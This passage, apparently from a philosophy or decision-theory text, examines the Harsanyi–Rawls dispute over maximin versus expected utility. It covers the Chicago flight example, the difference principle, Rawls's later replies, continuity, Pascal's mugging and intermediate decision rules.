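The flight gives this claim limited support. If v is 0.999, staying in New York is the best choice for anyone who thinks the chance of a crash is above 1 in 1,000. That probability is far too high for an airline flight, but it is nowhere near certainty. Staying implies a probability close to one only if the New York job is much worse. If v were 0.01, so that life in New York was barely better than death, staying would make sense only if the chance of a crash were above 99 percent. Maximin recommends staying at every value of v above zero, so only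 near-certainty of a crash would fit all of its recommendations.

In other cases, no probability fits even a single choice. Here is an example with three options and two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 |
| Option C | 4 | 4 |

Maximin picks C because its worst outcome is 4, while the worst outcome of A and of B is 0. Let q be the probability of State 1. The expected utilities are 10(1 − q) for A, 10q for B and 4 for C. A beats C whenever q is below 0.6, and B beats C whenever q is above 0.4. Every possible value of q meets at least one of these conditions, so C never has the highest expected utility.

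This is because the worst state for A is the best state for B. To arrive at C, you would have to treat State 1 as certain when judging A and State 2 as certain when judging B. That is not a belief about how likely the states are, though it would make sense if an opponent could see your choice before picking the state, as in the games that inspired Wald.

Wald's result about least favourable probabilities is consistent with this, because it applies when the chooser is allowed to randomise. If you toss a fair coin to decide between A and B, your expected utility is 5 in either state, which is better than the 4 from C, so the toss is now the maximin choice. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the two states are equally likely would also be happy with the toss. So even here, the probability that matches the maximin choice is one half rather than nearly one.

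A party in the original position could face a similar choice among a society that favours farmers at the expense of miners, one that does the opposite, and one that treats them alike. A party who picks the third does not have to think they are more likely to be a farmer than a miner, or the reverse. They may be giving up too much for security, but Harsanyi is wrong to attribute a far-fetched belief to them.

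Harsanyi's argument is stronger when he says that people cannot escape the consequences of a foolish decision by pointing out that they never assigned any probabilities. Someone who turns down the Chicago job cannot defend the choice by saying they never thought about how likely a crash was, because they could have looked it up.

### Where maximin and expected utility agree

Harsanyi accepts Rawls's point that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions. He claims that this happens only when the option maximin picks has the highest expected utility available, or almost the highest. When maximin and expected utility maximization recommend very different things, he says, expected utility maximization is always the reasonable rule.

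This fits many of the easy cases. Taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50 percent is sensible by either rule, and in Rawls's gain-and-loss table the maximin choice also has the highest expected gain if the circumstances are equally likely. The table with options A, B and C supports Harsanyi too. Choosing C means accepting 4 when tossing a coin between A and B would give an expected 5 in either state, so C is the worse choice whatever q is.

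But suppose that C pays 5.5 in both states. It then beats the coin toss, and maximin still picks it. It also has the highest expected utility when q is between 0.45 and 0.55. If q is 0.2, however, A has an expected utility of 8, well above C's 5.5, and someone who knows that q is 0.2 should take A. Someone with no idea what q is can't tell whether maximin and expected utility agree, so they can't use Harsanyi's test to decide whether C is reasonable. Harsanyi would tell them to settle on a subjective probability first, but he and Rawls disagree about whether they should. His examples of unreasonable maximin choices, such as refusing to fly or to cross a street, give little support to a claim about what is *always* reasonable, because in most of them everybody knows that the danger is small.

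### If you can also die in New York

Under his table, Harsanyi mentions in parentheses that he takes the chance of dying in the near future from anything other than a plane crash to be zero. This looks like a harmless simplification, but the example depends on it. Suppose that a car might kill you on the way to work in New York:

| | Plane crashes | Fatal accident in New York | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
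| Take the New York job | v | 0 | v |
| Take the Chicago job | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The worst outcome is now death in both rows, so plain maximin ranks the jobs equally and no longer forbids the flight. The same goes for Harsanyi's examples of streets and bridges, because people who never leave the house can still die in a fire.

The change hardly affects expected utility. If the chance of a fatal accident is r in both New York and Chicago, the break-even probability for the flight goes from 1 − v to (1 − r)(1 − v), which is almost the same when r is small.

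The tie avoids one absurd result but leads to another. Almost everything people do carries some risk of death, so plain maximin could not guide most of their decisions. AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* reports an estimate of one death per 97 million airline boardings, and says that a day of skiing is about 73 times as risky as boarding a flight and a day of skydiving more than 400 times. Maximin ranks all three equally, and it would also rank an ordinary flight to Chicago equally with a flight on a plane that crashes half the time. So Harsanyi is right that maximin fails as a general rule for everyday life, although in realistic cases it fails because it gives no guidance, not because it keeps everyone at home.

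Leximin breaks the tie, but which job it picks depends on how we draw the table. In the table above, the next-worst outcomes are v in New York and 1 in Chicago, so leximin picks Chicago. But a car could also kill you in Chicago. If we add a column for this, the Chicago job has two outcomes of 0 and the New York job still has only one, so leximin picks New York. If we then merge the two ways of dying with the Chicago job into one column, it picks Chicago again. The risks are the same throughout, so it is hard to see why the number of columns should matter.

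Another way to save maximin is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Someone who ignored risks below one in a million could fly to Chicago and still use maximin for more likely dangers. This is probably closer to how cautious people think. But it requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, and it only moves the violation of continuity to the threshold, where a tiny increase in a risk's probability could change it from irrelevant to decisive.

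### Patients and students

Harsanyi's remaining counterexamples target the difference principle. In the medical one, a doctor has two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia, and enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer, and the drug could prolong his life by several months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the doctor should treat the cancer patient, since he is the less fortunate of the two, while common sense and utilitarianism favor treating the otherwise healthy patient.

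The difference principle does not obviously do this. Suppose that both patients are 40, that the healthy one would live to 80 with the drug, and that we judge each life by its length. If the healthy patient gets the drug, the two lives last 80 and 40 years. If the cancer patient gets it, they last 40 and about 40.5 years. The shorter life is 40 years in both cases, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient. To get Harsanyi's result, we have to add that cancer has already made the cancer patient's life worse than the healthy patient's would be if he died now. This is possible, but Harsanyi's example does not establish it.

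The educational case is more convincing. A society of two people has met both their material needs and has some indivisible resources left over. It could teach higher mathematics to the first person, who is exceptionally gifted and longs to learn it, or give remedial training to the second, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. Suppose mathematics would raise the first person's utility from 50 to 90, and the training would raise the second person's from 10 to 11. The second person is worse off either way, so the difference principle requires the training, although teaching mathematics would do forty times as much good. Harsanyi then imagines a larger society in which a very expensive treatment could slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but only if some of the most brilliant people lost all access to higher education. The difference principle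 would require the treatment however many people lost that access.

Rawls is aware of such implications and defends them by appeal to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replies that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities, or at a stretch their property, for other people's benefit. He argues that denying people resources that never belonged to them does not use them as a means. If it did, he adds, ignoring the mathematician's great need for the sake of someone else's trivial one would be an even clearer case of using a person that way.

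Rawls had also warned that counterexamples should be used with care, because every theory is probably wrong somewhere and what matters is which one is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi accepts this for minor details but not for a theory's basic principles. He thinks Rawls's theory and utilitarianism usually have similar practical implications, so the unusual cases where they differ are the ones that can help us choose between them. Rawls later objected, in 1974, that Harsanyi's counterexamples are too small in scale for his principle.

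These examples differ from the flight, where the passenger risks their own life and gets the benefit if all goes well. In the educational case, nobody faces any risk, and the person who loses is not the person who gains. You could therefore take the flight and still support the difference principle, because you think one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss, or refuse to fly and still be a utilitarian about education.

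Harsanyi connects the two kinds of case through the original position, where differences between people become risks for a single chooser. With only two people in the society, the chance of being the disabled person is one half, far higher than the chance of a plane crash. The larger society is a closer match. If it has a million members, a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone has a one-in-a-million chance of being the person who needs the treatment, and giving that possibility absolute priority looks much like refusing to fly. But while the passenger will almost certainly land safely, someone in the society of a million is certain to go without the treatment.

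## Rawls's replies from 1974 to 2001

Rawls answered some of Harsanyi's criticisms before Harsanyi published them in June 1975, two years after writing his review. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned economists who had started using maximin to study income taxes that the name covers "two very different things". One is the rule for choosing under uncertainty, which the example of the flight to Chicago counts against. The other is a standard for judging how fair a distribution is, such as the difference principle. Rawls promised reasons for this standard that would not depend on the rule.

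The difference principle can apply where the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty does not. Suppose a legislator knows exactly what everyone will earn under each of two tax plans. She has no use for a rule about uncertainty, but she still has to decide whether a gain for the rich can make up for a loss for the poor, and the flight example doesn't help her decide. In 1971, though, Rawls had compared the parties' reasoning to the maximin rule and presented his two principles as the result. Without that link, he needs other arguments for the difference principle.

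### Harsanyi's postscript

Rawls also replied to the examples of the patients and the students. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle," he wrote, so it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat its students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" in a postscript to his review.

Harsanyi says his examples have nothing to do with scale. A doctor deciding which of two patients gets the only dose of antibiotic faces the same kind of choice as a country dividing its doctors and medical resources between the patients who would benefit most and the most hopelessly ill. In any major country, that choice affects several hundred thousand people at any time. Similarly, an education budget could help several hundred thousand gifted students a great deal or several hundred thousand severely disabled people a little. Harsanyi asks whether Rawls believes that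 one set of moral principles governs situations with more than some number x of people and another governs the rest, and what could determine x.

The question about x is unfair to Rawls because he did not draw the line by number of people. His principles are for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, which people are born into and cannot easily leave. A hospital with a million patients would still fall on the micro side. But this doesn't answer the larger examples, because health and education budgets are matters of law, and Rawls wants legislators to pass laws that conform to the principles of justice.

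Rawls has a better answer in his account of who the worst-off are. He compares people by primary goods such as income, and assumes that they are all "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". On that assumption, the worst-off are the poorest people rather than the sickest, and the difference principle doesn't send the whole health budget to hopeless cases. But the principle then gives very little guidance about illness. Arrow had already described a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. If only income counts, the haemophiliac is as well off as a healthy person with the same salary. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but he would then have to say how much income a given amount of health is worth, and Harsanyi could raise his example of the patients again.

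The postscript also quotes Arrow, who thinks that maximin and utilitarianism differ little in practice, and that maximin would have unacceptable consequences "if the world were such that they really differed". Harsanyi accepts the second claim but thinks that the two do differ in some important cases. He asks why anyone should choose a theory that often does much worse than utilitarianism and never does better. His argument is too quick, because whether maximin ever does better depends on which cases we look at. Harsanyi's cases are about medicine and schooling, while Rawls's are about religious and political liberty, where utilitarianism looks much less attractive.

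Harsanyi accepts a modest use of maximin in economics, because it requires less information about people's utilities. If a study based on maximin finds that the top marginal tax rate should be 50 percent, a utilitarian can infer that the right rate is at most 50 percent, and probably a little lower. He says few people would have objected if Rawls had claimed only this.

### Separating liberty from income

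In "Reply to Alexander and Musgrave", a response to two economists, Rawls (1974) reorganised his whole argument, comparing his two principles with two different rivals. He kept this arrangement in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), his final account of the theory.

One rival is the principle of average utility on its own. The other, which the *Restatement* calls restricted utility, guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum, and maximises average utility within those limits. Hubin had used a similar proposal of Hare's against Rawls. Restricted utility removes the worst dangers of utilitarianism without adopting the difference principle.

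Rawls says that the maximin rule is decisive against average utility, but that he doesn't use it against restricted utility. Under restricted utility, the parties can no longer end up with anything intolerable. He concludes that the case for the difference principle does not depend on extreme aversion to uncertainty. Many readers had thought it did, which he blames partly on "faults of exposition" in his 1971 book.

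Rawls instead offers an argument from reciprocity. We can illustrate it with the curve from the discussion of his billion-dollar counterexample, where the income of the worst-off is 20 − (x − 60)²/100, in thousands of dollars, and x is the income of the better-off. The difference principle stops at x = 60, because beyond that the better-off can gain only at the expense of the worst-off. Suppose that the two groups are equally large, that income measures utility, and that the social minimum is 15. Restricted utility then continues to about x = 82, which gives the better-off about $22,000 more each and the worst-off $5,000 less. Rawls's parties start from equal division, so they ask whether those who gain less could accept the terms, and he thinks those people could accept stopping at 60 but not at 82.

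This is a reasonable view of fairness, but it doesn't depend on a theory of choice under uncertainty, and Rawls himself calls this comparison less conclusive than the one with average utility. He also makes the comparison confusing, because he says that the maximin guidelines play no part in it but then says he will in effect argue that the guaranteeable level is satisfactory, which is one of the rule's conditions. Perhaps he means that people who already have a satisfactory minimum have little reason to want more, whatever rule they follow. If so, he still has to answer Hubin's point that people with far more than they need clearly prefer a large raise to a small one.

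The argument from reciprocity does protect the difference principle from the flight example, but not from the patients and students.

### The conditions restated

Rawls still uses the maximin rule to argue against average utility, and in a footnote to that argument he replies to Harsanyi. He says he never proposed the rule for all cases of risk and uncertainty. Doing so would be "simply irrational, as Harsanyi argues", and on this "there was, and is, no disagreement". For Rawls, the only question is whether the rule is a useful rule of thumb in the very unusual circumstances of the original position. He adds that the parties could even do without it. He thinks the rule is useful mainly because thinking about the worst outcomes forces people to work out what their fundamental interests are.

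He then restates the three conditions and explains what it would take for each to hold fully:

- The parties have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. This holds fully when the concept of probability does not even apply.
- The guaranteeable level is quite satisfactory. This holds fully when the level is completely satisfactory.
- The worst outcomes of all the other options are significantly below the guaranteeable level. This holds fully when they are altogether intolerable.

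In 1971 Rawls asked how much the chooser cares about getting more than the minimum, but he later asked how good the minimum is. It is easier to show that the minimum is good than that the chooser cares little about getting more, since people can find their situation quite satisfactory and still want to improve it. But a good minimum is also a weaker reason to ignore possible gains.

Rawls adds that the guaranteeable level is the position of the least advantaged people in a society that fully realises his two principles. How good the level is therefore depends on how good such a society would be. He says some readers had mistaken it for a natural level below which a person's utility plunges towards minus infinity.

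The *Restatement* also explains what to do when the conditions hold only in part, which the 1971 account did not. Rawls says that the maximin rule applies if the other options risk something altogether intolerable, provided that the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory and the probabilities are at least partly unreliable. In the comparison with average utility, he gives ignorance of probabilities "a relatively minor role".

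Rawls does this partly to stay out of disputes about the nature of probability. He keeps his requirement that probabilities have some basis in fact, but now acknowledges that a thoroughgoing Bayesian would not accept it. The parties know, for example, that their society has the resources and education to sustain a constitutional democracy, but not whether its people have the political will. Germany between 1870 and 1945 had the resources but not the will. History has had more aristocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but Rawls doubts that we can infer from this how likely each one is.

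Giving probabilities a minor role is harder than Rawls suggests. If the guaranteeable level is completely satisfactory, so that anything more is worthless to the chooser, the safe option is at least as good as the others in every state. It therefore has the highest expected utility whatever the probabilities, provided that disaster is possible, so choosing it requires no special rule. This may be the point of Econlib's complaint about "complex solutions to problems which have been assumed away". But if extra gains have some value, a low enough probability of disaster would make the risk worth taking, at least for anyone who accepts continuity. The parties' ignorance of the probabilities then matters a great deal.

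### Why trustees may not gamble with liberty

Rawls replies to that last point that the parties in the original position are trustees for the citizens they represent. He says those citizens would never put their basic liberties in jeopardy when a satisfactory alternative was available, so their trustees may not do it for them in the hope of more material wealth.

To show that average utility does put liberties in jeopardy, he no longer relies on slavery and serfdom. He asks us to consider a society in which a large majority would benefit from limiting the political and religious freedom of a small, weak minority. Here is a version with numbers. Under equal liberty, everyone has a utility of 100. If the state restricts the minority's religion, members of the majority have 102 and members of the minority have 60. When the minority's share of the population is m, average utility under the restriction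 is

102(1 − m) + 60m = 102 − 42m.

This is higher than 100 whenever m is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so the principle gives smaller minorities weaker protection. If the minority makes up a tenth of the population, average utility under the restriction is 97.8 and the principle forbids the restriction. If the minority makes up a hundredth, the average is about 101.6 and the principle requires the restriction.

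For Harsanyi's chooser, m is also the probability of belonging to the minority, so the restriction becomes a gamble like the flight. Rawls wants the parties to refuse it however small the chance of losing. Most people will agree with him about religious freedom and with Harsanyi about the flight. I suspect this is because somebody is certain to bear the loss from the restriction, as in Harsanyi's educational example. That is a moral reason to reject the restriction, but it doesn't show that a self-interested person who might be anyone would be irrational to risk it.

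Calling the parties trustees does not rule out the gamble either, because a responsible trustee usually takes small risks for worthwhile benefits. Parents, for example, put their children on planes to visit their grandparents. In Rawls's argument, his view of the liberties themselves rules out the gamble. On Rawls's view, someone who would accept a slightly worse position for minority religions because they might belong to the majority has not understood what religious convictions are like for the people who hold them.

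He also returns to his 1971 argument that the parties must be able to keep their agreement. A person who takes a chance alone can fully intend to recover their position if things go badly. The parties can't do this, and they can't claim that a bad outcome surprised them, since they knew that average utility might require restrictions on their liberty. People can therefore honestly agree to fewer things than they could rationally choose.

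This is how Rawls answers the charge that the parties are abnormally cautious. In 1981, the economists Roger Howe and John Roemer modelled the original position as a game in which groups may withdraw once they know their positions, and hold a new lottery for incomes. If people withdraw whenever the lottery would raise their expected income, everyone with a below-average income wants to leave, because the expected income from a new lottery is the average. They concluded that only extreme risk aversion could keep people committed to Rawls's principles. Rawls replied that people would stay because the principles already secure their fundamental interests. He had written in 1974 that risk aversion comes in "as a consequence, not as an assumption".

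### The flight under the 2001 conditions

Even Rawls's relaxed conditions don't hold for the original flight, for the same reasons as the 1971 conditions. Changing the example is more revealing. Suppose the New York job is good, and the only flight to Chicago is with a new airline that has no safety record. The table shows each change alone and both together. Like Harsanyi's example, the table leaves out other ways to die in New York.

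| | Are the probabilities unreliable? | Is the New York job satisfactory? | Does flying risk something intolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor job, established airline | No | No | Yes |
| Good job, established airline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poor job, new airline | Partly | No | Yes |
| Good job, new airline | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row meets the conditions in the *Restatement*, so if they apply to personal decisions, you should turn down the Chicago job.

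But this may be far too cautious. Suppose the New York job is now so good that you would risk death to get the Chicago job only if the chance were below 1 in 10,000. Barnett put the risk for all the world's airlines from 1968 to 1977 at about 1 in 350,000. The new airline would have to be about 35 times as dangerous as that for staying to have the higher expected utility. It has no record, but if it flies ordinary planes with licensed pilots, there is good reason to think it isn't that dangerous, so Harsanyi could make nearly the same objection here.

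An untested type of aircraft would be different. If reasonable estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, you couldn't tell whether it was above or below the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000. You therefore couldn't tell whether the flight was worth it, and staying in the good job would be easy to defend. Rawls asks whether the probabilities are partly unreliable, but we also need to know whether they are too unreliable to show if the risk is above or below the break-even probability.

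Rawls could reply that his conditions apply only to people agreeing on principles for their society's basic institutions, which is how he words the argument. That reply would keep his position consistent, but it would also mean that the three conditions do not justify maximin by themselves. Anyone who applies them to another kind of decision would then have to explain why they support maximin there too.

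### Whether Rawls concedes the point about expected utility

Harsanyi had claimed that maximin is reasonable only when it recommends an option with the highest, or almost the highest, expected utility. In the *Restatement*, Rawls says that the parties' use of maximin is compatible with maximising expected utility, but only if expected utility has "no substantive content". Utility in this sense is any function that gives higher numbers to the options that better serve the parties' fundamental interests, not a measure of pleasure or satisfaction.

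Harsanyi's utilities must reflect which gambles a person would accept, not just the order of their preferences, so they can show that a maximin choice is a mistake. In the earlier table, A gave 0 or 10, B gave 10 or 0, and maximin picked C, a certain 4, which never had the highest expected utility. But if utility only has to represent an order, someone who prefers C can replace the 4 with a 6. This keeps the outcomes in the same order, but C now has the highest expected utility when the probability of the first state is between 0.4 and 0.6. If utility is understood in Rawls's way, Harsanyi's claim is nearly empty, because the chooser can adjust the utilities to fit the choice.

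Arrow gives a more precise account of how close the two rules can get. Take any positive measure U of how well off a person is, such as income, and let the person's utility be −U⁻ᵃ, where a is a positive number. The larger a is, the more averse the person is to risk. For people with incomes U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ, ranking societies by average utility is then the same as ranking them by

W = (U₁⁻ᵃ + U₂⁻ᵃ + … + Uₙ⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a),

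and as a grows without limit, W approaches the lowest income. Take the earlier pair of societies and treat the numbers as incomes: 2, 8 and 11 in the first, and 4, 5 and 6 in the second. The second has the higher average utility as soon as a is above roughly 0.47, so it doesn't take an extreme fear of risk to prefer it. When a is 10, W is about 2.00 for the first society and 3.95 for the second, very close to their lowest incomes.

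Arrow concludes that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism. At every finite value of a, though, a better prize can outweigh a small enough chance of the worst position, while under maximin no prize can. So no choice of utilities makes maximin, as a general policy, equivalent to maximizing expected utility, even in Rawls's purely formal sense.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard put a related question to Rawls. If everyone's utility falls steeply below the guaranteeable level and is almost flat above it, two of the conditions for maximin hold because of the curve's shape, and a utilitarian could recommend Rawls's principles too. Rawls accepts that such a curve could represent his view, but he denies that this makes him a utilitarian, because he bases the curve on what free and equal citizens need rather than on what people actually want. He says that any theory of justice could be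 expressed with a "suitably doctored" utility function.

Rawls also suggests that Harsanyi, too, adjusted his theory to get the result he wanted. In later work Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as malice, envy and the pleasures of cruelty, from his calculations. Rawls asks what entitles a utilitarian to do this, and whether it relies on an unstated theory of rights. It's a fair question, since a purely formal theory of rational choice gives no reason to ignore a cruel person's preferences.

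But even a steep curve doesn't protect minorities of every size, as Rawls wants. In the example of the religious minority, equal liberty had the higher average utility only if the minority made up more than 4.8 percent of the population. If the restriction left its members with a utility of −1,900 instead of 60, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent, but no finite number would bring it to zero. Rawls therefore has to deny that there is always some rate at which a rational person would exchange one interest for another. If a utilitarian insists that there is, he says, the two sides have reached an impasse. This is the old disagreement about continuity, confined to the basic liberties. Rawls gives up maximin as a general rule, but he does not accept that a small enough risk to those liberties is worth taking for greater wealth.

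## Later work on what separates Harsanyi and Rawls

Daskal (2015) argues in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Rawls's central disagreement with Harsanyi is his refusal to risk the basic liberties, and that this is a disagreement about continuity. Few people had traced the disagreement to continuity. Daskal notes that the philosopher Mathias Risse thought continuity might be controversial only where eternal salvation or damnation is at stake.

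The more familiar explanation of the difference is that Harsanyi's chooser has a probability of being each person, while Rawls's parties have no such probabilities. Rawls then needs a reason to withhold them. The veil of ignorance is meant to make people impartial, but the philosopher Derek Parfit objects that an equal chance of being anyone would make them just as impartial (quoted in Kurtulmus, *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*). If Rawls withholds the probabilities only because doing so leads to the principles he prefers, his argument is circular.

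The economist Amartya Sen offered another reply to Harsanyi. Harsanyi's utilities represent a person's preferences among gambles, and Sen doubted that these utilities also measure how well off the person is. If they don't, their average is not what a utilitarian wants to maximise. Daskal grants that this reply may well work, but he doesn't think it explains what Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about.

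### Continuity and the three conditions

If Rawls rejects continuity, there is a line between lives with the basic liberties and lives without them, and no benefit above the line is worth any risk of falling below it. A party who accepts this first compares the chances of ending up above the line, and considers other benefits only if those chances are equal. In the example of the religious minority, equal liberty keeps everyone above the line, while the restriction gives a party a chance m of falling below it, where m is the minority's share of the population. The party therefore chooses equal liberty for every m above zero, which no finite utilities could guarantee.

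This argument requires much less than Rawls's three conditions. The party can know m exactly, so the probabilities don't have to be unreliable. The party can also care a great deal about getting more than the guaranteeable level, because no gain could justify the risk anyway. Daskal makes this second point and concludes that Rawls wavers between two arguments. One relies on a discontinuity, and the other relies on small gains and large losses. Daskal regards the latter as an ordinary utilitarian argument, though he expects Rawls would dislike the description. Hubin's objection about pay raises applies only to the utilitarian argument.

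However, Daskal argues that rejecting continuity does not rescue the difference principle. Restricted utility, the rival that maximises the average after guaranteeing the liberties and a social minimum, already keeps everyone above the line. In the earlier example, the worst-off had $20,000 under the difference principle and $15,000 under restricted utility. To use discontinuity to favour the difference principle, Rawls would need a second line between $15,000 and $20,000. If the social minimum rose to $19,000, he would have to move that line up too, and nothing about people's fundamental interests would explain why. Daskal is also unsure whether such lines make sense for the rest of Rawls's view, although he suggests that a discontinuity may support part of the first principle, which covers basic liberties.

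Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, is more sympathetic to the original argument and says that critics have misread the satisfactory minimum. On his reading, it is not a minimum level of primary goods, and the difference principle does not supply it. If he is right, calculations of how much people value income above some threshold, such as Hubin's, do not address the minimum Rawls meant. But Kaufman's reading is hard to reconcile with the *Restatement*, where Rawls identifies the guaranteeable level with the position of the least advantaged under both of his principles. It also leaves the difference principle without direct support from the maximin argument, since that argument would then secure a minimum that the difference principle does not provide. Daskal's criticism of Rawls has much the same implication.

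### The cost of giving liberty absolute priority

Philosophers call this kind of priority lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Lexical priority looks attractive when the effects of a policy are certain.

The priority of the basic liberties is far more demanding under risk. Suppose that one budget gives the liberties a 99 percent chance of surviving the century, with an average income of $50,000. A second budget pays for more judges and election monitors, which raises the chance to 99.0000001 percent but cuts the average income to $10,000. The parties would have to prefer the second budget, because any reduction in the risk of losing the liberties, however small, outweighs any other gain. Since almost every public decision has some slight effect on that risk, income would almost never count.

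Rawls could say that the priority of liberty limits what laws may do and doesn't apply to every remote risk to liberty. A legislature may not restrict a religion to make people richer, but it may build a road with money that could have hired another election monitor. This is a sensible way to run a country, but it is less clear that it helps the argument from the original position, because the parties' refusal to gamble was meant to justify the priority of liberty. If they would accept a tiny extra risk to their liberties in return for better roads, continuity holds for them, at least for risks of that kind.

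Kurtulmus defends a narrower rejection of continuity. In his starting example, most people say they would not accept any risk of death to get $1,000 instead of $10. But the economist David Kreps points out that most of them would also drive five miles to pick up $1,000, although driving slightly raises their chance of dying. Like Stefánsson on the dropped £5 note, Kurtulmus replies that people's willingness to take such a risk doesn't make refusing it irrational. He also thinks we imagine the two cases differently, since we need money to live a decent life and getting it involves some danger. In his view, continuity fails only for a person who is already guaranteed a decent life and would be risking it for extra income.

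This fits the flight to Chicago fairly well, since someone in a tedious and badly paid job may need to take risks to have a decent life. It is less convincing for people who already have one. Many of them would still drive five miles for $1,000, and Daskal observes that people take painkillers for headaches even though the pills carry some risk. Kurtulmus also allows risks that come with the activities of a good life, but the exception is so broad that it is hard to tell which everyday risks his view would forbid.

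His argument is stronger for whole lives, which are what the parties in the original position choose between. A guaranteed chance to pursue worthwhile projects and close relationships is plausibly worth more than a gamble between having them with more money and not having them at all. Someone could ask exactly where a life stops being of this kind. Stefánsson's argument about losing one more day of life raised the same difficulty, and so does a sequence that Kurtulmus takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. In that sequence, one death is less bad than some number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of slightly less painful injuries, and so on down to sprained ankles and mild headaches. If each step is right, one death is less bad than some large number of mild headaches.

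Kurtulmus compares this to the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand doesn't make a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something into a heap, yet 100,000 grains do. Each step seems right only because "heap" is vague. We describe pains and lives in equally vague terms, such as "disabling" or "easy to ignore", so we accept every step even though one of them must be wrong. This makes it less of a problem that nobody can say where the line is.

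He then argues that the vagueness leaves the parties uncertain even if they know that they have an equal chance of being anyone. His analogy is a patient who will die without a certain dose of a drug, doesn't know exactly how large the dose must be, and can pay for it only with the winnings from one of three lotteries. Each prize is equally likely. The last three columns show the chance of affording the dose at three possible prices:

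| Prizes | Average prize | Dose costs £35 | Dose costs £70 | Dose costs £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60, £50, £40 | £50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| £80, £80, £10 | £56.67 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| £110, £30, £10 | £50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The patient knows all the odds but still can't tell which lottery offers the best chance of survival. Kurtulmus doesn't claim that this justifies maximin, only that the parties face uncertainty rather than risk. Harsanyi would tell the patient to assign probabilities to the possible doses. That seems right for a drug, because there is a fact about what dose cures the disease. It is much less obviously right for a vague line, where there may be no fact to be uncertain about.

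### When a tiny probability decides for expected utility

Expected utility has a matching problem. An outcome with probability p and value L adds pL to an option's expected utility, so a large enough L will decide the choice however small p is. Suppose a safe option is worth 100 and a gamble yields either L or nothing. If the chance of winning is one in a trillion, the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever L is above 100 trillion.

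The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a story called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, promising to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal's utilities have no upper limit and he assigns the promise a fixed probability above zero, the mugger can always name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility.

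The same arithmetic looks reasonable in less extreme cases. In the Chicago flight example, the New York job is worth 0.999 and the risk of a crash is one in a million. If a crash would also kill a thousand people on the ground, and you care about each of their lives as much as your own, the expected loss is about the same as the gain from the better job. With a million people on the ground, a risk of one in a billion would make the choice just as close. It is reasonable to give more weight to a risk when it threatens more people, but this reasoning has no natural stopping point, and for extremely small probabilities the chooser's estimate may be little more than a guess.

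Defenders of expected utility can put an upper and a lower limit on utility. Savage's axioms even require this, as the mathematician Peter Fishburn showed. If no reward can be worth more than a thousand wallets, Pascal can ignore any promise he thinks has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kept. But as outcomes get close to a limit, further differences hardly matter. Saving another million lives might then count for almost nothing because so many people were already safe.

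Maximin is still more extreme than expected utility, because it can let a very unlikely outcome settle the choice even when the stakes are modest. But a critic who rejects maximin because it is absurd to let tiny probabilities decide should admit that expected utility can allow this too.

### The flight under three other rules

The flight example can be used to compare several rules that lie between maximin and expected utility. As before, the Chicago job has a utility of 1, the New York job 0.999 and death 0, and the chance of a crash is one in a million.

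Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome gets 90 percent of the weight, the flight scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is less than staying in New York scores, so you should stay. The weight reflects the chooser's optimism, and the calculation ignores the probability of a crash. A passenger who follows the rule can therefore be too cautious, staying at a weight of 90 percent even if planes crash once in a billion flights, or too reckless, flying at a weight of 99.95 percent even if nine planes in ten crash.

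The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) that does use probabilities. The chooser starts with a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one, calculates each option's expected utility at every point in the range, and judges the option by the lowest result. For the flight, the lowest result comes from the highest plausible chance of a crash. If the range goes up to 1 in 100,000, the flight scores 0.99999 and the chooser takes it. If it goes up to 1 in 10, the flight scores 0.9 and the chooser stays. The choice changes when the top of the range passes 1 in 1,000, which is also the break-even probability under ordinary expected utility.

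This rule also explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment, which maximin couldn't. The chance of drawing a red ball is exactly 1/3, while the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst expected payoff is therefore $33 for a bet on red and $0 for a bet on black. "Black or yellow" wins two times in three whatever the mix, but "red or yellow" could win as rarely as one time in three. Someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule will choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, as most people do.

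Their rule becomes expected utility if the range shrinks to a single probability, and maximin if it covers everything from 0 to 1. In these terms, Rawls has to show that the range of plausible probabilities extends past the break-even point, but not that the parties know nothing at all. The rule's weakness is that the most pessimistic estimate in the range determines the decision. If one alarmist persuades you to raise the top of the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, that can keep you in New York, even if every other estimate is close to one in a million.

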